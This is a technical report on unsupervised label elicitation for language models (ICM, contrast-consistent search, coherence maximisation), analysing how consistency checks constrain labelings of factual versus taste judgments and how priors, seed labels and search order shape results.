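| Five pairs of poems, stated both ways | Not both True | 243 |

The stricter rule, which Wen and colleagues use in their worked example, reduces the count from 243 to 32. The 211 labelings it excludes are those with at least one tie, including the one that marks all ten claims False. Excluding that labeling matters because the constraint is mainly there to prevent all the claims from getting the same label. The "not both True" rule prevents every claim from being marked True but still allows every claim to be marked False, whereas the exactly-one rule prevents both.

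The gap between the rules widens as the dataset grows. A hundred rival answers to one question have 101 consistent labelings, while fifty pairs of poems have 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, even under the exactly-one rule. Separate factual questions also multiply the count, but more slowly. Ten questions with ten rival answers each have 11^10 consistent labelings, or about 2.6 × 10^10.

In the general case, Qiu and colleagues divide the possible answers into sets of mutually exclusive answers and pick one from each set, so the number of complete assignments is the product of the set sizes. For N separate pairs, that product is 2^N. Wen and colleagues' Alpaca training set has 2,048 examples. Even if that figure already includes both versions of every comparison, making 1,024 pairs, the exactly-one rule leaves 2^1,024 labelings, a number with 309 digits.

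### Two candidates per question

If a factual question has only two proposed answers, its constraint is formally identical to the one for a preference pair.

| First claim | Second claim | "5 pencils per box" and "4 pencils per box" | "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| True | False | Allowed | Allowed |
| False | True | Allowed | Allowed |
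| False | False | Allowed, unless one answer must be right | Allowed, unless ties are impossible |

A program that receives only labels and this table can't distinguish arithmetic from taste. Contrast-consistent search always uses two candidate answers. Burns and colleagues note that these only need to be mutually exclusive, so they can be "positive" and "negative" for a film review as well as "yes" and "no". In 2023, Farquhar and others proved that arbitrary features can satisfy such a check.

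In the GSM8K test set, for example, each problem has two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. Under the exactly-one rule, a hundred of these problems have 2^100 possible labelings, as many as a hundred pairs of poems. For a realistic picture of what enforcing consistency does for arithmetic, Shrivastava and colleagues used the training set instead.

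Arithmetic therefore has no advantage over taste when the data consist of isolated pairs. Its advantage comes from larger groups of rival claims and from entailments that connect different questions. Claims about taste occasionally form a large group too. If a contest has one prize, at most one of ten claims of the form "this poem deserves the prize" can be True, which leaves 11 labelings. But any of the ten claims could still be the True one, and that label doesn't help to rank the other nine poems.

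### Links between questions

Suppose a program is labeling answers to two questions about Arnel, who has ten boxes of pencils. The candidates for the number of pencils per box are 4, 5 and 6, and the candidates for the total are 40, 50 and 60. If exactly one answer to each question is right, there are nine possible labelings. Multiplication rules out six of them, because 4 goes only with 40, 5 with 50 and 6 with 60. Adding a third question, whether Arnel has more than 45 pencils, doubles the possible labelings to 18, but still only three are consistent, because the total determines the answer.

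In contrast, each new pair of poems doubles the number of labelings the checks allow, whatever labels the earlier pairs have. A model's certainty that one poem is better than another therefore settles only the reverse claim about the same two poems, while certainty that each box holds five pencils settles the other two linked questions.

Richer logical links also give a check more chances to find errors. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events generated from data on stock returns. They computed the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance to a stock rising and a 60% chance to it not rising should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rises, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Whoever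 sells both bets collects $1.20 and pays out $1.00. The method doesn't require knowing what the stock did. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, and more of it when the events had richer logical relationships.

However, the absence of a guaranteed profit is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to a rise and 10% to no rise is coherent, and so is one who reverses those probabilities.

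Judgments of taste can also be logically linked. "This poem deserves ten stars out of ten" entails "this poem deserves at least nine", and so on down to "at least one". These ten claims form a chain and leave 11 labelings, as the claims about Arnel's pencils do. The labelings correspond to the scores from zero to ten, all of which are still possible. A second poem has 11 labelings of its own, which makes 121 combinations for the two, because nothing like the number of boxes connects their scores. Two responses to one query may be more closely connected, for example if one is at least as good as the other on every criterion.

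### When the same items recur

Transitivity can rule out a labeling only if the comparisons form a loop of three or more items, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Alpaca has only one comparison per query, so transitivity rules out none of the 2^N possible labelings of N separate pairs.

Other datasets reuse their items. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses human comparisons of summaries, with an average of 6.29 comparisons per instance. Transitivity has the greatest effect when a dataset compares every item with every other. With n poems there are n(n−1)/2 comparisons. If ties are impossible, each comparison has two outcomes, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns. Of these, n! are transitive, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

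A transitive pattern must have one poem that beats all the others. If every poem lost to some other poem, you could start anywhere and keep moving to a poem that beats the current one. With finitely many poems, you would eventually return to one you had already visited, and transitivity would make that poem better than itself. So there is a top poem, and any of the n poems could be it. The same argument applied to the remaining poems gives n−1 candidates for second place, n−2 for third, and so on.

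| Poems | Comparisons | All patterns | Transitive patterns | Share that is transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10^13 | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

Liu and colleagues give the total number of patterns for K items as 2^K. This is a mistake, since four items would then have only 16 patterns in total, fewer than the 24 that are transitive.

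Allowing ties increases the counts. If each of the ten comparisons among five poems can also end in a tie, there are 3^10 = 59,049 patterns. If a tie means "equally good", 541 of them are consistent. If a tie can also mean that two poems are on a par, two ties no longer imply a third, and 4,231 are consistent. Chang's judgments about the coffee and the two teas are consistent only if a tie can also mean "on a par".

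Transitivity gives no reason to favor any particular order, even when it rules out all but one in 9.7 million patterns. Five poems can be ordered in 120 ways. Swapping A and B pairs each order that has A above B with one that has B above A, so A is above B in exactly 60 orders and below it in the other 60. The same is true of every other pair.

Transitivity becomes useful once some labels exist. Ranking A above B leaves 60 of the 120 orders. Ranking B above C as well leaves 20, and in all of them A is above C. Four well-chosen labels (A above B, B above C, C above D and D above E) leave a single order, so they also decide the other six comparisons. If all four labels are the wrong way around, the six comparisons inferred from them are wrong too.

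The initial labels have to come from a source other than the logical checks, and a program needs quite a few of them. In the worst case, each answered comparison rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Five poems have 120 possible orders, and six answers can distinguish at most 2^6 = 64, so ranking the poems can take at least seven comparisons. For ten poems, the worst-case minimum is 22 of the 45 comparisons, so transitivity can save the labeler up to about half the work.

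### Reversed orders and flipped labels

Reversing every preference in a strict order (a ranking without ties) produces another consistent order, in which "A is better than B" becomes "B is better than A". Asymmetry still holds because the reversal only swaps which claim in each pair is True. For transitivity, suppose the reversed ranking puts A above B and B above C. Then the original ranking put C above B and B above A, so by transitivity it also put C above A. The reversed ranking therefore puts A above C.

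The 120 possible orders of five poems form 60 pairs of opposites, and both orders in a pair are equally consistent. If each comparison appears in both directions and ties are impossible, reversing every preference is the same as flipping every label.

Flipping every label on factual claims usually produces a contradiction. If one of ten rival answers is True, the flip makes nine True. If all ten are False, it makes all ten True. Both results violate the rule "at most one is True", and the same happens with any group of three or more rivals. Flipping can also violate one-way entailments. It is false that Arnel has more than 60 pencils and true that he has more than 40. Flipping both labels would mean he has more than 60 pencils but not more than 40. Of the 11 consistent labelings of the chain of ten claims, only all-True and all-False remain consistent when flipped.

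The difference depends on the form of the claims as well as their subject, since a ranking of rivers by length can also be reversed without contradiction. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) extended contrast-consistent search to rankings, many of them factual, such as countries by size. They treated A, B, C and C, B, A as the same order and reversed a predicted order whenever the reverse matched the correct answers better, so their pairwise accuracy could not fall below 50%.

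Stoehr and colleagues consider this a smaller shortcoming for rankings than for true and false statements, because the order can be read off directly and only the two ends need interpreting. That is reasonable for countries ranked by size, where anyone who knows that Russia is larger than Canada can tell which end is which. For poems, someone has to judge which end is better. Even then, a single judgment can only decide between an order and its reverse, and five poems have 59 other such pairs.

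Compound claims can reveal flipped labels but not reversed preferences. The test with "and" that Burns and colleagues proposed has a counterpart with "or". If two claims have opposite truth values, joining them with "or" makes a true claim. Flipping every label would mark the joined claim False and one of its parts True, which is a contradiction. The test also catches flipped labels on preference claims, but labels that follow reversed preferences pass it. Suppose one reader prefers poem A to poem B and poem D to poem C, and another has the opposite preferences. Both should label "A is better than B, or C is better than D" True, the first because they prefer A to B and the second because they prefer C to D.

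### Whether the correct labeling survives

Narrowing the possible labelings to a few is useful only if the correct one is among them. One TruthfulQA question asks for cities that get less rain than Boston. Wen and colleagues print an answer that names San Francisco and Los Angeles, but an answer that named Phoenix would also be true. Their stated rule, that two different answers cannot both be True, would exclude the correct labeling, which marks both True. Their actual check avoided this problem only because it used the benchmark's correct labels.

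For GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues require solutions with the same final number to have the same label. This reduces the count further, so ten solutions with four distinct final numbers have only five consistent labelings. But the rule can exclude the correct labeling, because the reference labels in Wen and colleagues depend on the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. A solution that reaches 5 pencils per box through two errors that cancel out should be False, but the rule requires it to have the same label as a sound solution with the same answer. For poems, the exactly-one rule excludes the correct labeling whenever two poems are tied.

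Even if the correct labeling passes the checks, a method still has to select it. Suppose one of ten rival answers is right, and a program picks at random from the 11 consistent labelings. On average, it gets 83% of the labels right but identifies the right answer only once in 11 tries. Marking every answer False would get 90% right. By comparison, picking at random from the 32 consistent labelings of five pairs of poems gets half the labels right on average, assuming there are correct labels and no ties. The 83% is high mostly because nine of the ten answers are wrong, so high accuracy on a dataset with many rivals is not good evidence that a method has found the truth.

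An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that making labels more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. They randomly flipped 10% of the labels in their comparisons of summaries. Then they ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and used the ranking to derive a new, larger set of comparisons with no cycles. They trained one copy of a language model on the flipped data and another on the new set.

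The model trained on the repaired data gave cycle-free judgments for 95.4% of sampled groups of five summaries, up from 91.9%. It agreed with human judges 70.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the model trained on the flipped data. The test set of 200 instances was too small for this drop to mean much, but the extra consistency did not appear to bring the model closer to the human verdicts.

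## How the model's prior selects one labeling

When many conflicting labelings pass every consistency check, a search still returns only one, and consistency cannot explain which. Early evidence about what determines the choice came from contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe on a model's activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question.

### Any yes-no feature satisfies the check

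Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. Let h be a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of words, and let the probe return h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version. The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities that do not sum to 1, and here it is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1, so the total loss is 0.

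A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing every probability p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged. (The proof uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favored low probabilities.) Since the loss has separate terms for each question, making this replacement for only some of the questions also leaves it unchanged. Flipping the right questions therefore turns any probe into one with the same loss and any desired classification, so all 2^N classifications of N questions are tied. The exactly-one rule leaves the same number of labelings for N pairs of poems.

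These theorems only show that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute a word count from the activations, and even if one can, training may never find it. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the probe that training finds depends on inductive biases from the prompt, the model and the optimization algorithm. They see no theoretical reason why these biases should favor truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

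They then tested which features the probes pick up. In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative using activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing, for contrast-consistent search and for two simpler methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which groups them into clusters. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word.

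Fifty contrast-consistent search probes used the same prompts, model and loss, and differed only in their random initialization. A substantial number of them separated Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy and the others did not, so the initialization alone made the difference.

In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then stated either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, before the final question. The methods now accurately predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and the 50 probes no longer split. Her opinion was apparently prominent enough for the probes to find it from any starting point. However, the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the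 prompt's two uses of "positive" or "negative" match.

The third experiment is closer to a judgment of taste because the prompt described Alice's general outlook but did not give her answer to the final question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. Alice was an anti-capitalist who answered correctly except when the topic was "company", a word she refused to say. The probes again differed only in their initialization. Almost half of them answered as Alice would on texts about companies, while probes in general did well on other topics. Answering correctly and answering as Alice would both follow a coherent rule. The two simpler methods were less affected and stayed accurate on company texts.

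The effects were weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. A clear effect required five statements of Alice's opinion, and her unstated dislike of companies had little influence. These models are also old, but Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem to persist in newer ones, even if later methods added more consistency checks. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and many such sets of beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues still found that unsupervised methods predict labels mainly by salience, or how readily the model treats a concept as the one the task is about.

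### Guaranteed improvement toward every coherent target

Making a model more consistent can still make it more accurate. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) prove this under certain conditions in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They call a model coherent if it gives the same probabilities for inputs that should have the same answer, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method uses a projection to replace the original model with the closest coherent one, where distance is squared error or one of several related measures.

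Suppose a model must choose the better of two poems. It gives poem A a probability of 80% when A comes first in the prompt and 60% when B comes first. The order should not matter. If both orders are equally common, projecting the model onto the closest coherent model in squared error gives A a probability of 70% in both orders. The table shows the average squared error before and after the projection for three readers whose opinions might be the correct target.

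| Target probability for A | Error before | Error after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (prefers A) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50% (undecided) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0% (prefers B) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Each reader gains 0.01, which is also the squared distance between the original model and its projection. The theorem generalizes this result:

distance(target, projection) ≤ distance(target, original) − distance(projection, original)

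The last term, the guaranteed gain, is the same for every coherent target, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Mohri and colleagues also prove that, for common distance measures, the projection maximizes the smallest gain over all coherent targets. That goal is sensible when the target is unknown, but it doesn't help to identify the target.

One of the guarantee's two main conditions is that the set of coherent models must be closed and convex, so that any mixture of two coherent models is also coherent. Probabilities satisfy this, but True and False labels do not, since a mixture of "A is better" and "B is better" is not a definite label. If a program rounds the 70% up to a definite label for A, the error for the reader who prefers B rises from 0.49 to 1. ICM assigns definite labels, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

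Second, the target must be coherent, though a further theorem relaxes this condition for nearly coherent targets. With squared error, the projection is still certain to improve the model if the target's distance from the coherent set is less than a quarter of the distance the projection moves the original model. A rule that wrongly forbids ties could put the target much further from that set.

Even when both conditions hold, the gain may be small. If the rules allow everything, every model is already coherent, so the projection changes nothing and the guaranteed gain is zero. Adding a correct rule shrinks the coherent set, so a model's distance from it grows or stays the same. Arithmetic has many such rules. If the only rule for poems is that the order of presentation should not matter, a model that gives the same poem 70% in both orders gains nothing, however poor its taste.

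The direction of the verdict also comes from the original model. A model that started at 20% and 40% would end up at 30% and favor B, with the same guaranteed gain of 0.01.

### Joint probability under the pretrained model

Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the logarithm of the answers' joint probability under the original model, so it depends on that model. They illustrate this with two questions about taste: which sauce goes on burgers, and which goes with fries. The invented prior below gives the probability of each pair of answers, with negligible values rounded to zero.

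| | Burgers: mayonnaise | Burgers: mustard | Burgers: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

No logical rule excludes any of the nine pairs. If the model answers each question separately, mayonnaise is less likely both times, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative. The joint probabilities reverse this result. Mayonnaise on burgers has a probability of 0.3 and makes mayonnaise on fries certain, so the pair has a probability of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Mustard on burgers has a probability of 0.35 but gives ketchup on fries a probability of only 0.5, so that pair has a probability of 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. In base-2 logarithms, the coherence scores are −1.74 and −2.51, so the mayonnaise pair scores higher.

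Without the minus sign, these scores give the number of bits needed to record the answers in a code based on the model's probabilities, so the most coherent answers are those that take the fewest bits.

Whether the most coherent answers are also the best depends on the goal. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions on which the answers match a set drawn from the distribution that generates the data. Suppose the table describes real eaters. Mayonnaise for both foods matches a random eater on 30% of the questions, while mustard and ketchup match on 35%. But mayonnaise for both is more likely to match the eater on both foods at once (30% against 17.5%). Maximizing coherence therefore reproduces the answers of the most common type of eater, which may differ from the most popular answers to each question.

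An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that something similar can happen to writing style. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant model, 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, a program repeatedly rewrote the answers using the other answers as context. The scientific answers drifted toward the style of the emotional ones, even though there were three times as many scientific answers. One answer about photosynthesis eventually included praise for the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, photosynthesis doesn't require that style, so the drift must have come from the model's own probabilities.

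### Why the supervision is in the prior

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner that has some correct labels and many unlabeled questions. The learner scores possible answers by how well they fit the known labels, minus a penalty for the length of their description in bits. This length depends on the prior behind the code. They prove a lower bound on the learner's accuracy and show that the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is the natural choice of prior because it has learned from the largest available sample of text.

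Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a higher lower bound does not guarantee higher accuracy in practice. Their theorem also assumes that the learner is guarding against very rare bad outcomes, and they have not compared their penalty with rival ones in experiments. Most importantly here, the learner still uses some correct labels, so the theorem does not apply directly to ICM, which uses none.

To close this gap, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable number of unlabeled questions, maximizing coherence alone gives asymptotically the same result as fitting known labels with the penalty. Their argument relies on two approximations that they do not prove. The first is that a model's total training loss is roughly linear in its accuracy times the number of examples. The second is that averages over questions stabilize as the number of questions grows.

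A simpler identity, which they do prove, explains why the idea is plausible. Write T for the data the model learned from and L for a set of new labels. For a model that follows the rules of probability exactly,

log P(L | T) + log P(T) = log P(L) + log P(T | L)

The first term is the coherence of the new labels under the trained model. The second term is constant because training is over. Choosing the most coherent labels therefore maximizes the right-hand side, which is higher for labels that are simple in themselves and make the training data easy to predict. The training data, through the prior, thus serve the purpose that known labels serve in ordinary supervised learning. Language models follow the rules of probability only approximately, so the identity is approximate for them.

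The quality of this supervision depends on the training text. Correct arithmetic explains most worked sums better than any particular mistake does, so labels that fit the text tend to be correct. In one experiment, a small assistant model rewrote its answers to 100 GSM8K problems for 40 rounds without being given any correct labels, and its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. But text about poems comes from readers who disagree. Several conflicting labelings might each fit part of that text well, and the highest-scoring one would reflect the taste to which the model assigns the highest probability.

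Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on a conspiracy theory that is coherent but false. They reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining data and so start with a low score. For this to work, the correct answers must be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. They leave open whether the prior is enough to determine a unique best set. The reply is weaker for poems, because an unusual ranking of them may be improbable without contradicting any fact in the data.

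### Two concepts of "better"

Joint probability gives the prior a fixed weight, but ICM maximizes mutual predictability, which the prior can leave almost unaffected. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result.

Suppose a model has two possible concepts of a better poem, vivid imagery with a prior probability of 0.9 and regular meter with a prior probability of 0.1. Whichever concept is in use, each label has a 10% chance of being wrong by that concept. Each of N pairs of poems has one label, since the exactly-one rule fixes the reverse claim, and the two concepts disagree on half of the pairs. A labeling that always follows imagery and one that always follows meter both pass every check.

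The joint probability is about 0.9 × 0.9^N for the imagery labeling and about 0.1 × 0.9^N for the meter labeling. (Each labeling could also arise from the other concept through errors, but this adds very little unless N is tiny.) The imagery labeling is nine times as probable, a gap of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, whether there are ten pairs or ten thousand.

Mutual predictability hides only one label at a time. With 100 pairs, the concepts disagree on 50 of them, so the labels of at least 49 disputed pairs remain visible. In the meter labeling, all of those labels favor meter. Each one multiplies the odds of meter by nine, so the first cancels the prior and the rest make the model practically certain of meter. The model then gives the hidden label a probability of 0.9. In the imagery labeling, it is just as certain of imagery and gives the hidden label the same probability, so both labelings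 score about −15.2 bits.

| Pairs of poems | Gap in joint probability | Gap in mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.19 bits | 2.19 bits |
| 4 | 3.02 bits | 1.66 bits |
| 6 | 3.15 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 10 | 3.17 bits | 0.009 bits |
| 20 | 3.17 bits | 0.0000003 bits |

With ten pairs and ICM's usual weight of α = 50, the gap in mutual predictability contributes 0.3 points to the overall score, while a single inconsistency between labels lowers the score by 2. If ICM used joint probability with the same weight, the gap would contribute 110 points.

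The two measures differ because joint probability includes predictions that the model makes from few or no other labels. If the labels are added one at a time, the first disputed pair accounts for 2.19 of the 3.17 bits, the second for 0.83, the third for 0.13, and all later pairs together for less than 0.02. Mutual predictability excludes these early predictions because the model always predicts each label from all the others.

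*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) contains a general form of this point. The logarithm of the joint probability of N labels is the sum of N averages, one for each number p from 1 to N. Each is the average log probability of a hidden label given the labels that remain visible, taken over all ways of hiding p labels. Mutual predictability is N times the average for p = 1, where the prior has the least influence.

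Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures roughly agree once further labels barely change the model's predictions. The totals in the example do roughly agree, differing by at most about 3.3 bits even when they are in the thousands. But that difference contains nearly all of the prior's preference for imagery over meter.

Mutual predictability can even favor an improbable answer. In the sauce example, mayonnaise for both foods gets a perfect score of 0 because each answer makes the other certain, while mustard and ketchup get −2. Suppose the probability of the mayonnaise pair fell from 0.3 to 0.04 and each of the four other pairs rose to 0.24. Mustard and ketchup would then have six times the joint probability of the mayonnaise pair, but the mutual predictability scores would stay the same.

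The prior still affects ICM because the search begins with few labels. Before any disputed pair has a label, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to the imagery verdict on such a pair. One label that favors meter lowers this to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.18. From then on, the model's predictions favor meter, and each new label that follows them makes the meter verdict more probable on the remaining pairs. Returning to imagery would require changing many labels, but ICM gives each redrawn claim its more probable label, so it would not change the first one.

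In this example the prior carries exactly as much weight as one disputed label. A stronger prior would carry more, and the odds against an obscure concept can be enormous. Wen and colleagues found that ICM did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. But when two concepts are almost equally likely under the model's prior, the first few labels, which ICM chooses at random, can outweigh it.

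## How starting labels and search order affect the result

ICM's first labels influence later ones because each labeled claim joins the worked examples in the prompt for the next claim. The ninth label therefore depends on the eight random seeds, and the tenth depends on the seeds and the ninth label. The program can redraw a seed later and correct it, but by then the model judges the seed partly by labels that the seed helped to produce.

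### Eight random labels

The example with vivid imagery and regular meter shows how much the seeds can matter. The calculations are original to this report. As before, the model gives imagery a prior probability of 0.9 and meter 0.1, and each label has a 10% chance of contradicting the concept in use. Suppose the eight seeds cover eight different pairs of poems, and the two concepts disagree on four of those pairs.

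On the four pairs where the concepts agree, any label is equally likely under both, so it leaves the odds unchanged. On a disputed pair, a label that favors meter multiplies the odds of meter by 9, and one that favors imagery divides them by 9. The odds of meter start at 1 to 9. If k of the four disputed labels favor meter, the odds become

(1/9) × 9^k ÷ 9^(4−k) = 9^(2k−5)

The program labels the seeds at random, so the four disputed labels have 2^4 = 16 equally likely patterns. The table also gives the odds for a stronger prior of 1,000 to 1 in favor of imagery.

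| Disputed seeds favoring meter | Patterns out of 16 | Odds of meter, prior 9 to 1 against | Odds of meter, prior 1,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 59,049 | 1 to 6,561,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 729 | 1 to 81,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 to 1 | about 1 to 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 729 to 1 | about 6.6 to 1 |

With the weaker prior, meter takes the lead if at least three disputed seeds favor it, which has a probability of 5/16, or about 31%. With the stronger prior, all four must favor it, which has a probability of 1/16, or about 6%.

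If the concepts disagree on half of all pairs, four seeds are disputed on average, but the number can vary. With this variation included, meter leads 23% of the time under the weaker prior and ties with imagery another 17% of the time. Under the stronger prior, meter leads about 4% of the time.

Adding random seeds makes the prior matter less. With 100 disputed seeds, meter would lead 46% of the time under the weaker prior and 38% under the stronger one. With no seeds, imagery would always lead. ICM still needs a few seeds, despite the noise they add, because a real pretrained model has to infer the task from the prompt, whereas this model is built to compare poems by one of two concepts.

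### The order of the draws

The same seeds can lead to opposite results if the program draws claims in a different order. Suppose the prior odds favor imagery 8 to 1, which avoids exact ties, and the four disputed seeds split evenly. Imagery is then ahead by 8 to 1.

If the program first redraws a seed that favors imagery, it hides that label and predicts it from the others. Two of the remaining disputed labels favor meter and one favors imagery, so the odds are 9 to 8 in favor of meter, and the program changes the label to the meter verdict. At ICM's usual weight of α = 50, this raises the score by about 86 points, so the program keeps the change. The odds now favor meter on every disputed pair the program might draw, old or new, and the search ends with the meter labeling.

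If the program starts by redrawing a seed that favors meter, or by labeling a new disputed pair, the new label favors imagery, and imagery stays ahead for the rest of the search. The two runs differ only in the first draw, but they end with opposite verdicts on every disputed pair.

### A search that forgets its starting labels

In theory, a search can avoid this dependence. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a claim at random and draws a new label according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives True a probability of 0.8, the label becomes True 80% of the time, whereas ICM would always choose True. Qiu and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the starting labels no longer matter, provided that a series of single-label changes, each with nonzero probability, can turn any labeling into any other. How often the search then visits a labeling depends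 on that labeling's coherence. In its basic form, the search would spend 90% of its time on labels generated by imagery and 10% on labels generated by meter.

However, "enough rounds" can be a very large number. Gibbs sampling changes one label at a time, so to get from a mostly meter labeling to a mostly imagery one, it must pass through an even split. With four disputed pairs, even splits have a total probability of 6 × 0.09², or about 5%, so the search often switches between the two labelings. With 50 disputed pairs, the total probability is about 9 × 10^−13, or roughly one round in a trillion, so in practice the search would stay with whichever concept it reached first.

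Qiu and colleagues warn about such slow mixing. Their algorithm has a setting that makes probable labels more likely to be chosen, and raising it too quickly can trap the search in a narrow region before it has explored enough. They keep the setting moderate and stop early. The theorem does not cover ICM, which always proposes the more probable label.

### Correct, random and wrong seeds

Wen and colleagues worried that ICM might fail after a bad start and that they had avoided this only by luck. Eight independent random labels have a 1 in 256 chance of all being wrong, so a few runs would probably not reveal the problem. They therefore ran ICM on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from seed labels that were all correct, random or all wrong. They used the resulting labels as examples in a long prompt and measured accuracy on test questions.

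Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting labels that were all wrong caused only a moderate drop in accuracy. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the search's ability to correct early mistakes.

This is good evidence that ICM can recover from bad seeds on a factual task where the model has a strong prior. In the poem example, four disputed seeds that all favor meter multiply its odds by 6,561, so imagery would need prior odds of more than 6,561 to 1 to stay ahead. A model may well favor the truth this strongly on questions about popular misconceptions, but there is less reason to expect such a strong prior for one respectable taste in poetry over another.

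TruthfulQA's consistency check leaks information about the correct labels, which doesn't happen with preference pairs. This leak may also have helped the recovery. Shrivastava and colleagues add that it can affect predictability. When several false answers contradict one another, marking them all True makes a confusing set of examples, which favors marking them all False.

Nobody appears to have published the same three-way comparison for a task of taste. The closest figure from Wen and colleagues is the spread of 0.7 percentage points in Alpaca accuracy across three runs. If each run had new seeds, this suggests that the seeds had little effect on accuracy. The labels could still have differed between runs, because two labelings that each agree with human raters on 68% of pairs could disagree with each other on as many as 64%.

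### Random labels as examples

Shrivastava and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested several components of ICM separately to see which ones accounted for its performance. In the simplest test, they put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, half True and half False, and asked the model to label new claims. They measured how much of the gap each method recovered between the model's score without examples and its score with many correctly labeled ones. For example, if those scores are 50% and 70%, a method that reaches 66% recovers 80% of the gap.

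| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

For fine-tuning, the gap is the difference between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. The program labeled 512 claims, trained the model on them, and used the updated model to label the next 512.

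Random labels had their most striking effect on Alpaca. A single randomly labeled example made the model significantly more accurate than no example, and brought its accuracy within one percentage point of what it achieved with correctly labeled examples. A random label could hardly have taught the model which responses people prefer. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that examples clarify the task and its answer format even when the labels are random.

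This result suggests that the model's existing concept of a helpful response roughly matched the raters'. But one random label is only a mild test of that prior. Several labels that all fit a different concept, such as a preference for short answers, would be a harder test.

The labels mattered more on the factual datasets. Four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. However, GSM8K accuracy peaked at about 61% with random labels, while 16 correctly labeled examples raised it to about 68%. On the pairs of blog posts, random labels made the model significantly less accurate than no examples.

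Bootstrapping, which uses the predictions from one round as the examples in the next, repaired most of this damage. On the blog posts, one round was enough to match the results from correct examples, while GSM8K needed at least two rounds for much improvement. Starting from random examples instead of the model's own first guesses made little difference, so on these datasets the model's later predictions apparently mattered more than the starting labels. The blog posts are especially informative because their only constraint is asymmetry, as with poems. But each pair of blog posts had a correct answer, which the model could identify about 75% of the time without examples.

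To enforce consistency, the program took each preference pair and marked the claim the model was more confident in as True and the other as False. Fine-tuning on first guesses corrected this way almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, though not for TruthfulQA. The improvement on Alpaca depends on the model usually being more confident in the claim that human raters favor.

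### When the search drifts away

Good early labels do not guarantee a good final result. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on a batch of 256 Alpaca claims, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labeled the whole batch. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65% and slowly fell to about 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that they had used the same settings, and other researchers they talked to had similar problems.

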